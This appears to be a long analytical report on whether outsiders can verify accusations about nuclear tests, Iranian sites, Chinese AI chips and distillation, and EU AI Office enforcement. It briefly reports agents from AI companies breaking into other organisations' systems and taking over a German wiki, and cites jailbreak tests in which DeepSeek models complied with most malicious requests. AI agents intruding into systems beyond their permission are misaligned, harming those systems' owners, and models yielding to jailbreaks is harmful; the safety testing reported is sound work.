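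Satellite images from earlier dates might be a better test, because someone would have had to dig the cavity before any explosion. By Kitov's figures, a one-kilotonne explosion needs a cavity about 20 m in radius, and the volume scales with the yield. A 300-tonne explosion would therefore require removing about 10,000 cubic metres of rock, or some 27,000 tonnes. If China did that in the tunnel area, it probably put the spoil somewhere a satellite could see, but quite possibly before March 2020.

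Escaping gas would be better evidence than any picture, because radioactive traces can show that a blast was nuclear. Nobody has announced finding such traces. Kitov notes that vaporised material may seep out through cracks in hard rock, whereas thick salt can seal it in. American aircraft can collect the traces, but US officials have not said whether they did. When Brumfiel asked whether the government had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer.

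His answer would matter a great deal. If an informant had named 22 June and analysts then found a signal at that hour, the signal would corroborate the claim. If analysts had instead combed years of recordings for something that looked like a blast, finding one small event would mean much less, because small events are common there.

Kitov's work shows how common small seismic events are in the area. He reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June by searching for signals similar to those of known past events, a method that can detect events about ten times weaker than routine processing can. He found 30 events in an area of roughly 750 by 780 km, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 UTC, and he thought this suggested open-pit mining and other industry. The disputed signal, at 9:18, falls within those hours. The events were detected automatically, and no analyst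 has reviewed them. Kitov also does not single out the 9:18 signal, so his study is evidence about background activity but does not explain the signal itself.

### Two signals, 12 seconds apart

SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (August 2026), a German study, gives more weight to the American claim than NORSAR did. It also finds the evidence inconclusive, but it interprets the second signal as the cavity collapsing after the blast. It argues that a 10-tonne signal, multiplied by 20 to 40 to correct for decoupling, means a real yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, which is too large for the chemical experiments the treaty allows.

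The yield argument is circular because the yield looks nuclear only if one already assumes the blast was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity built to hide it. Without that assumption, there is no reason to multiply the yield, and a 10-tonne chemical blast in ordinary rock would give the same signal.

A collapse should happen where the explosion did, but the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 km apart. According to Osugi, both are also more than 100 km from the test site, while SWP places the source beneath it. Locations from such weak signals may be wrong by tens of kilometres, so these distances don't rule out a collapse. But they do mean that nobody outside government has shown that the event happened at the test site.

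In a public thread quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, a seismologist also noticed that the trace US officials released shows a signal about ten seconds before the one they had aligned with the first waves of known earthquakes. If the blast came before the collapse, the earlier signal should be the explosion, and it is unclear why the officials aligned the later one. They may have a good reason, but they have not published it.

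Piotrowski (2026), in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, recalls that in 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test. He also suggests that US agencies are probably confident about the alleged 2020 Chinese test, because members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it. That seems weak support, since those members rely on what the agencies show them.

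### What could settle it, and what has changed

China probably has the best evidence. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, mostly closed to foreigners, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that data from nearby stations could settle the matter. China could release the data, much as Upstage opened its training records. SWP treats China's failure to offer a convincing explanation as a reason for suspicion. But a state that routinely hides its nuclear work might refuse to explain itself even if it had done nothing wrong, so this failure is modest evidence at most.

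The treaty allows on-site inspections, which could look for a new underground cavity, but only once it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

The claim remains unproven, though no outsider has refuted it. Public doubts do not seem to have changed Washington's position. Yeaw later told a Strategic Command symposium that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. The gap in monitoring has had more effect. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing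 Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the blast as imitating a decoupled nuclear explosion. Kommersant's *WSJ* relays a Wall Street Journal report that American officials have been pressing China in confidential talks to respond to the allegation, and have proposed placing seismic instruments and radiation sensors. More stations close to the site would address the weakness that NORSAR identified.

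### Chinese AI models: what anyone can rerun

American claims about Chinese AI vary in how much of their evidence is available to outsiders. The easiest to check come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. When the testers used a common method of bypassing safety training, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

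Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, a university with enough hardware can run the same models and repeat the tests that use public benchmarks. Outsiders had reached similar results on capability and safety. Epoch AI estimates from capability scores that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent 50 harmful prompts to the original R1, and it blocked none.

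They also tested American models, and the results complicate CAISI's account. An open-weight Llama model from Meta failed on 96% of the prompts and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26%. Weak safeguards may therefore depend as much on how a developer trains and releases a model as on the developer's nationality. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, so its choice of comparisons deserves some scrutiny. Critics can check its findings by running the tests again on other models.

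### DeepSeek's chips

Claims about hardware are harder to check. In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China, passing on outside accounts, wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that US rules barred from export to China. One prominent account came from SemiAnalysis, which had estimated in January that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Its estimate included roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and most of the rest were H20s, a weaker version for the Chinese market.

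SemiAnalysis relies heavily on industry contacts and does not publish enough for others to reproduce its count of DeepSeek's chips. Some of those chips would also have been legal to sell to China. The H800 was legal until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when SemiAnalysis wrote. The accusation that DeepSeek evaded export controls therefore depends on the H100s. An unnamed senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of them and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get round the controls. Nvidia replied that, by its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

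Public calculations cannot decide between the two accounts. The DeepSeek-V3 calculation would have given the same result if the company had used H100s and reported them as H800s, because the two chips have the same peak speed. The published weights don't show which chip was used either. DeepSeek's paper does describe elaborate workarounds for the H800's slower links, which a company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop. That is some evidence for its account of this one run, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned. DeepSeek later acknowledged having older A100s.

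In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules barred from China, and that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Naming a region gives analysts somewhere to look, but satellite images can't identify chips, as the analysis of Horinger in the same region showed. Checking the claim further would take customs records or a court case.

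### Copying by distillation

In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. The House committee later called this highly likely. OpenAI said it had seen signs of this but published little evidence.

Outsiders can check whether a model's answers resemble another model's. In its early months, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. In *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models trick questions about their identity and measured how closely their answers matched those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most of the well-known models they tested showed a high degree of distillation by these measures, so resemblance is a poor way to single out a culprit. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had not deliberately distilled OpenAI's models,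 but that its training data, collected from the web, contained many answers written by those models. This is plausible, since ChatGPT's text is common on the web, and such data would produce much the same resemblance.

Telling the two explanations apart requires the record of who sent which questions to OpenAI's service, and only OpenAI has it. Anthropic disclosed more in February 2026, when it said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of those exchanges. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text on which it trained V3. That small proportion doesn't make the accusation trivial, because a small set of well-chosen answers can still teach a model a good deal. But outsiders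 can't check the number of accounts or who was behind them.

| Claim | Who made it | What outsiders can examine | How testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models perform worse and are easier to misuse | CAISI | The models themselves | Testable |
| DeepSeek trained on the answers of American models | Sacks, House committee | Resemblance between answers, which has other possible causes | Partly |
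| DeepSeek holds large numbers of restricted chips | House committee, unnamed official | Sales rules, company statements, industry estimates | Partly |
| DeepSeek used shell companies to get chips | Unnamed official | Nothing, unless a prosecution or customs record becomes public | Untestable for now |
| DeepSeek trained its newest model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | Unnamed official | Images of buildings, which don't show the chip type | Untestable for now |

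Outside analysis has had its clearest effect on a claim that no government made. After R1's release in January 2025, many commentators took DeepSeek's figure of under \$6 million for V3's final training run as the cost of building the model. SemiAnalysis and others pointed out that the figure covered only that run, which anyone could check in DeepSeek's paper. But the companies and the US government hold the records that would settle the smuggling and distillation claims.

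## Can public analysis test an international secretariat's findings?

A secretariat can see records and equipment that outsiders can't, so its findings ought to be more reliable than a government's accusation. But the confidentiality that gives its inspectors access also makes the findings harder to check. The IAEA has by far the longest track record.

### How the IAEA reaches a finding

A state with a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors visit, weigh and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras behind. For each plant they then work out how much material has gone missing on paper:

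$$\text{MUF} = (B + R - S) - E,$$

where MUF is "material unaccounted for", $B$ the stock at the start of the period, $R$ what the plant received, $S$ what it shipped and $E$ what the inspectors found at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 200 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 100 kg left, but the inspectors find 97 kg. If the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg, a gap of 3 kg or more would turn up about one time in 15 with nothing missing. An outsider who knew these numbers could argue about whether one in 15 should worry anybody, but could not check the 97.

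Inspectors also wipe surfaces with clean cloths. Laboratories in several countries search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that the state never declared.

The balance covers only declared material. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the agency looks for anything else by combining what the state tells it, what its inspectors find and all other relevant information. This other information includes scientific papers, trade databases, news and social media. Software collects new documents from the web, analysts review and label them, and specialists validate the information before anyone combines it with inspection results. The agency also acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017. Its analysts compare them with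 the site plans that states submit and with older images of the same place.

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the intelligence that member states give it. In 2003 its staff showed, with little more than web searches, that documents the United States had given them about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were forgeries.

Some member states object to this. When the secretariat said in 2012 that it would weigh all such information together in judging each state, Russia led the objections. Critics feared that a hostile intelligence service could steer the inspectors with slanted or forged material that the accused state might never see. Parada and colleagues add a newer worry, that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to implicate a rival or to hide its own work. Independent analysts would be no safeguard against a forgery in a source they shared with the secretariat.

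Each year the IAEA publishes its conclusions and the number of states to which each applies. It sends its detailed reports on particular states to member governments in confidence. Many of these leak, so the public often learns the agency's reasoning from the press, but the underlying measurements are seldom released.

Outsiders are therefore likely to catch a secretariat mainly in omissions and faulty reasoning, and rarely in a bad measurement. The exposure of Natanz in 2002, before any inspector had visited, concerned an omission, and the CTBTO's first statement on Lop Nur left out two small signals. But NORSAR could also check the recording behind that statement, because the CTBTO shares its raw data with national data centres. Confidentiality is thus a bigger obstacle to checking measurements than any lack of skill outside the secretariat.

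### The textile mill at Hasaka

From 2009, IAEA experts thought that aerial photographs of a complex at Hasaka, in north-eastern Syria, resembled the plans for a centrifuge plant that Libya had wanted to build with help from A. Q. Khan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). Khan was a Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad, and the resemblance raised the suspicion that Syria had been another customer. The suspicion had some basis, since in 2007 Israel had bombed a Syrian building that most analysts believe was a secret reactor.

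The agency never published this as a finding. The suspicion circulated among officials until the Associated Press reported it in 2011. The Washington Institute, a think tank, wanted inspectors to examine the thickness of the factory's concrete floor, which might show whether the builders had meant it for centrifuges. Jeffrey Lewis (2011) was sceptical and asked what had first drawn attention to the site. The factory had a website, but that could have been a cover. Different searches dated the website's registration to January or December 2007, so it might have gone up before or after the Israeli raid.

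Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) describes how Paul-Anton Krüger, a German newspaper reporter, settled the question. He noticed manufacturers' logos on the machines in the website's photographs and phoned the companies. One representative remembered installing spinning machines there in 2003 and seeing the old East German ones thrown out. That led Krüger to the successor of the East German supplier, whose chief executive, Jürgen Grobe, had been the project's chief engineer from 1981 to 1984. Grobe described the layout before he had seen the satellite image. He said the main hall held more than 75,000 spindles for a blend of cotton and polyester.

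Lewis then found an American satellite image from May 1984 on which the main building is just visible. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer, Libya, dates from January 1984, when Grobe had been working on the site for almost three years. Neither source would be enough alone, because Grobe was recalling events from 30 years before and the image is too coarse to show what the building was for. But the two sources are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, and their construction dates agree.

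The IAEA experts had relied on a resemblance, which is weak evidence when there are many buildings to compare. If one large factory in 200 happened to look like the Libyan plan, a country with 400 such factories would have two innocent matches. The outsiders criticised this reasoning and also found a witness the agency didn't have, so they did more here than catch omissions and bad logic, as outsiders are mostly expected to do. Lewis points out that the agency could have made the same calls, but that a reporter can phone people without causing alarm.

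The correction also depended on somebody naming the site in public. After Lewis began writing about Hasaka, three knowledgeable people told him they had already heard of it. He argues that such a rumour can shape policy for years because nobody can examine it.

### Parchin

In November 2011 the IAEA reported, based on intelligence from member states it did not name, that Iran had built a large steel chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Iran had supposedly installed the chamber in 2000 to contain explosive tests for a nuclear weapon. Iran denied the claim.

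The Institute for Science and International Security had been watching the Parchin site in Iran since 2004. Its president, David Albright, said he had received a tip about explosives testing there. The institute then published images that it called "consistent" with nuclear weapons work, and a senior US official cited them as evidence, according to a critical article on Common Dreams (2012). In May 2012 the institute published pictures showing that Iran had razed two small buildings beside the suspect one, and said they increased concern that Iran was destroying evidence. The pictures appeared hours after the IAEA had shown diplomats what seemed to be similar images in a closed briefing, according to the Taipei Times (2012). The two accounts agreed that the buildings were gone, which is easy to see from above, but the images could not show why Iran had removed them.

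Robert Kelley took the opposite view. He had worked in the US nuclear weapons complex for more than 30 years and had been an IAEA director and a chief inspector in Iraq, according to 38 North's *Robert Kelley*. *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* (Kelley, 2015) relies mostly on engineering. The alleged chamber was 19 m long and 4.6 m across, inside a block of reinforced concrete. Kelley estimated that the steel weighed about 200 tonnes and the concrete about 700. Anyone can check the steel estimate. A closed cylinder of that size has a surface of about 308 square metres, so walls 70 to 100 mm thick, the range he gives, would weigh 170 to 240 tonnes.

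Kelley argued that nobody could have designed such an object in 1999 and 2000 and installed it in 2000. He also doubted that the Iranian factory named as its maker could have built it. Removing it later would have meant breaking up the concrete and cutting the steel, and he thought satellite images would have shown that.

Kelley's argument about removal is weaker than his argument about dates. The whole structure comes to 900 tonnes, or 45 loads for a 20-tonne truck. Iran began altering the site in early 2012, and IAEA officials first visited the building three and a half years later, so about one load a month would have been enough. Kelley conceded that dismantling was possible, though he thought it improbable. His explanation that Iran altered the site to test how good the IAEA's intelligence was is a guess.

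Kelley had a stronger case against a claim that images from July 2015 showed activity on two roofs at the site. *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (Kelley, 2015) compared the suspect roofs with those nearby. In an image from February 2013, most roofs in the complex were blank white because sunlight was reflecting into the camera. In one from October 2013, blotches appeared on the suspect roofs and on most others. The neighbouring roofs served as controls, as unrelated models do in a lineage test, and they showed that the blotches were not evidence of activity.

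On 20 September 2015 the IAEA's director general entered the building. He found no equipment, saw signs of recent renovation, and said the extensive work since 2012 had undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. Iranian staff wiped the surfaces for samples, and the agency vouched for the procedure. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA reported two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. It also said the evidence did not support Iran's account of what the building was for.

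Neither side could claim much from this. Kelley had written in *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran* (2013) that traces of uranium are hard to conceal, so the meagre result seems to favour him. But he also argued that the experiments the IAEA had described don't use uranium. If he was right, clean samples are weak evidence about whether the chamber existed. Outsiders had examined the agency's dates, its engineering and its failure to explain what the chamber was for. But the measurement that might have decided the matter came from the agency itself, years late, and outsiders had to take it on trust.

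### Damage to Iranian sites since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Within two weeks there were several public estimates of the damage, and they seemed to contradict one another.

| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | 21 June (Washington time) | Enrichment plants "completely and totally obliterated" |
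| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | 24 June | Programme set back by months |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 24 June | Centrifuge programme effectively destroyed, but enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges remain |
| Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general | late June | Severe but not total damage; some centrifuges could be running within months |
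| US Defense Department | 2 July | Programme set back by one to two years |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Grossi and the Defense Department could both be right, because Iran might be able to run a few centrifuges within months and still need years to rebuild its plants. The institute was describing the known plants, and its list of what remained matters most to anyone worried about a bomb.

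None of these estimates was based on an inspection of the damaged halls. Satellite images showed where bombs had entered the mountain above Fordow, Iran's deepest enrichment plant, but not the centrifuges inside. Grossi inferred very significant damage from the size of the bombs and the sensitivity of centrifuges to vibration, which is sound physics that any engineer could check. Governments may also have had intercepted conversations, but the IAEA was working largely from pictures that independent analysts could buy.

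The agency has not regained its usual advantage. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Grossi expected inspectors to return under an interim deal between Iran and the United States. At a UN Security Council meeting in October, he was still urging Iran to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). It also reported that attacks in a new war, which began on 28 February, had hit nuclear sites too. In November inspectors could visit only one Iranian plant, the Bushehr power station.

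The IAEA's last estimate, from June 2025, was that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kg, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. As solid uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, it would take up only about 130 litres. In practice Iran would divide it among many small cylinders, which a satellite could not find indoors. Grossi said in November that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq al-Awsat.

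The IAEA doesn't know the location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to see it the next day, but the bombing began before they could. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the agency's confidential report. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels, and satellite images have shown vehicles moving near the entrances. Outsiders can see those images too, but the images don't show what the vehicles carried.

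The secretariat has no access, so it has no new measurements for outsiders to check. It says it doesn't know how much enriched uranium survived, and public evidence supports that. Nobody outside Iran can currently give the amount, though independent analysts could still catch a false claim about something above ground.

### The EU's AI Office

The nearest thing to a secretariat for AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which receives confidential declarations, asks for documents and decides whether they are complete. However, it enforces one jurisdiction's law on companies and does not check whether states keep an agreement. The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* puts its staff at around 125.

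The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and so classifies it as posing a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model should not be classified this way. If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model on its own initiative or after a warning from outside the AI Office.

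The EU AI Act sets up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the presumption based on training compute. A simple majority of the panel must approve the alert, which has to state reasons and facts. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or start the procedure to designate it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

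Rough outside estimates could be most useful for establishing "reason to suspect", which takes much less evidence than proof. To be 95% sure that a model is over $10^{25}$ FLOP, an analyst needs an estimate 3 to 31 times that size, depending on Epoch AI's confidence label. With an estimate of exactly $10^{25}$, the model is equally likely to be above or below that figure, whatever the label. That is too weak a basis for a public accusation, but it might be a good reason to ask a company for its records.

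Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models above the threshold, and the Act requires the Commission to publish its own list. Comparing the two would be a simple test for omissions. If the Commission's list left out any of the nine models whose compute Epoch estimates with high precision, the omission would need explaining. Leaving out one of the eight models with no compute figure would be weaker evidence of a mistake. A model that appeared only on the Commission's list would suggest that Epoch had missed it.

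### Has anyone used the alert?

There is no public record of a qualified alert as of early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the scientific panel's 23 November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none, although it would not include an alert that the Commission did not make public.

The panel had little time to issue a qualified alert. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission would rely on these alerts for the year before August 2026, when its own enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, so for the first ten of those twelve months the panel had no members to send one.

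Since then the panel has contributed questions to the Office's requests for information. The Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concern security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, the Office judged the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. No publicly described request concerns training compute, and there is no sign that the Office has used an outside estimate of it.

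The panel may be using independent estimates of training compute without saying so. The European Commission lists compute measurement among the panel's areas of expertise, and some members work in independent research organisations. But members have signed confidentiality declarations, so one who saw a suspicious notification could not publish it. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission's AI Office can refuse. The panel lets outside experts tell the regulator what it has missed, but the public can't use it to check the regulator.

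A dispute over the law's reach could limit what the Office's findings cover. Some lawyers and members of the European Parliament say the Act does not apply to research and testing. The Commission replies that the Act does apply if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. If the critics are right, a statement that a developer had complied might not cover a model it had trained but never released. The IAEA's standard inspections had a similar gap and missed most of Iraq's secret work before 1991.

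For now, outsiders can check the Office best where the law requires something to be public. More than 30 companies received requests because they had not published summaries of the text and other content used to train their models. Anyone could have compiled much of that list by visiting the companies' websites. Outsiders can do much less when the declaration is confidential. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on an incident in which its agents took over a disused German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Act requires such reports without undue delay, and the incident happened in the spring. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI was late or whether the Office should have acted sooner.

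## How independent are the independent analysts?

An intelligence service, a secretariat and a think tank may all conclude that State B trained a forbidden model. Their agreement is strong evidence only if each could have been wrong without the others being wrong too. Working outside government doesn't guarantee that kind of independence. An analyst with no official ties may have relied on a picture that an official chose to release, while a government-funded group may have made its own measurement.

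### Separate errors and shared ones

Suppose a reader puts the odds that State A's accusation is true at 1 to 4, or 20%. An analyst then reports evidence of the training run. If analysts report such evidence 60% of the time when a claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the report is six times likelier if A is right. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 6 = \frac{3}{2},$$

which is 60%. If another analyst then finds equally strong evidence in separate material, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if she only relied on the earlier report, she would have said the same thing whether it was right or wrong. Her report multiplies the odds by 1, and the reader should stay at 60%.

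Readers seldom know which of these happened. Let $c$ be the chance that she in effect repeated the earlier report, and assume that otherwise she worked separately. Her report then multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{c + 0.6\,(1-c)}{c + 0.1\,(1-c)}.$$

| Chance that the later report repeats the earlier one | Multiplier | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 90% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 83% |
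| 20% | 2.4 | 78% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

A one-in-five chance that the second report repeats the first cuts the multiplier by more than half. Independent false reports are rare in this example, so if the claim is false, copying quickly becomes the most likely reason for a second report that supports it.

Analysts in this field commonly reuse information from others. Kristensen's estimate of China's warheads drew on statements by US intelligence, the Federation of American Scientists' study of data centres drew on Epoch AI's data, and several websites republish Epoch's numbers. The same figure on three sites may therefore come from a single estimate.

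### Who controls the pictures

Many nuclear and data-centre analysts rely on commercial satellite images, and a few companies sell the most useful ones. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. Vantor, formerly Maxar, is the other large American supplier.

On 6 March 2026, six days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran (CJR, *Blind Spots*, 2026). On 4 April it stopped releasing images of the region indefinitely, retroactive to 9 March. *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026) reports that Planet told customers the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold such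 images. Planet would still release images case by case if they were urgent or in the public interest. Vantor also restricted access to parts of the region but said the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with a request to all providers.

The stated reason was that Iran could use fresh pictures to aim at American and allied forces. The risk is real, but CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran has its own sources of satellite images. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center told the magazine that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem and that he wasn't sure an indefinite hold would. He guessed that embarrassment was a bigger reason for the hold. In the first days of the war, journalists had used Planet's images to show that a strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 175 people, was probably American.

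Since 1992 American satellite companies have needed a federal licence that lets the government make them withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution. In 2026 Planet withheld images at the government's request.

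The companies have good reason to agree to such requests. Governments are often the largest buyers of satellite images, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*. MigNews' *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (2026), citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that US defence and intelligence customers provide as much as 59% of revenue at some operators. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, up by more than 50% in 2025.

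A government that controls which pictures are released can mislead without faking any. Suppose there are five pictures of a suspect site, and each has a 60% chance of looking incriminating if the accusation is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If one picture chosen at random looks incriminating, it multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 6. But if the accuser releases only the incriminating pictures, the chance that the public sees at least one is $1 - 0.4^5$, or 99%, if the accusation is true, and $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, if it is false. The multiplier falls to 2.4, and the reader in the example should move from 20% to 38% instead of 60%. Nobody outside can tell whether anything like this happened in 2026, but the few pictures Vantor gave to the media early in the war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites.

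### What analysts used instead

Some newsrooms bought images from the French company Airbus. Others used the European Union's free Copernicus satellites. Bellingcat, an investigative group, mapped damage with a tool based on Copernicus radar data, which can be collected through cloud and at night. Findings based on these substitutes are slower and vaguer. Bellingcat's head of research said that without recent pictures the group had to qualify its conclusions more carefully, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

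American influence also reached European images. In May the head of a French satellite-data analysis company praised Copernicus for continuing without restrictions (Antena 3, *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman*, 2026). Bellingcat later found that pictures of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank had been arriving about 24 hours late since 28 March (Libnanews, *Satellite images*, 2026). In July the EU formally delayed images of part of the Gulf of Oman at Washington's request, then annulled the decision two weeks later (Digi24, *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit ale unor zone*). The European Commission confirmed on 5 November that it restricts some images but would not name the places. A day's delay does far less harm than an indefinite hold, but almost nobody outside knew about it for seven months.

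Planet's hold has partly ended. In early July the company restored access to its pictures of Iran, about 250,000 of them taken since 9 March, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), relaying a BBC report, adds that limits remained for Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) describes restored access across the Middle East more generally, but later reports fit the narrower account. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) described restrictions over the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon in mid-November, and Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still listed Gaza and southern Lebanon as restricted at the end of that month. It is unclear whether Planet now sells new pictures of Iran without delay.

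The restrictions may also become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

Buying from several countries is only a partial remedy. Washington cannot directly order a Chinese or Korean company to withhold pictures, but those companies answer to governments too, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. Common Space, a non-profit group that a former Maxar manager co-founded, wants to build a satellite for journalists and aid workers outside American control, but it still has to find a suitable country and the money.

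The effect of a hold on images of data centres depends mostly on how long it lasts. Epoch AI dated the construction at Horinger from images taken months apart, so a 14-day delay would have changed almost nothing, while an indefinite hold would have ended the series. The US government would have little reason to hide a Chinese data centre, but it might well want to hide an American one that did military work. MigNews lists Edwards Air Force Base in California among the places with gaps in commercial coverage. A check that works only on one side's sites would be of little use to an agreement between rivals.

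### Who pays the analysts

Epoch AI's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of the grant-maker's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, whose models Epoch studies. Epoch also does paid work for AI companies, and one such contract damaged its reputation.

In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch did not say so publicly until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

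Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake in not being more transparent and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI so that Epoch could verify results.

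In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests may have used different versions of the model, different amounts of computing and different sets of problems, but Epoch did publish a result that was awkward for its client. Its estimates of training compute show no obvious favouritism either, since it revised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from below California's threshold to well above it. This is only partly reassuring, because a funder could just as easily influence which questions an institute never asks, and outsiders can't see those.

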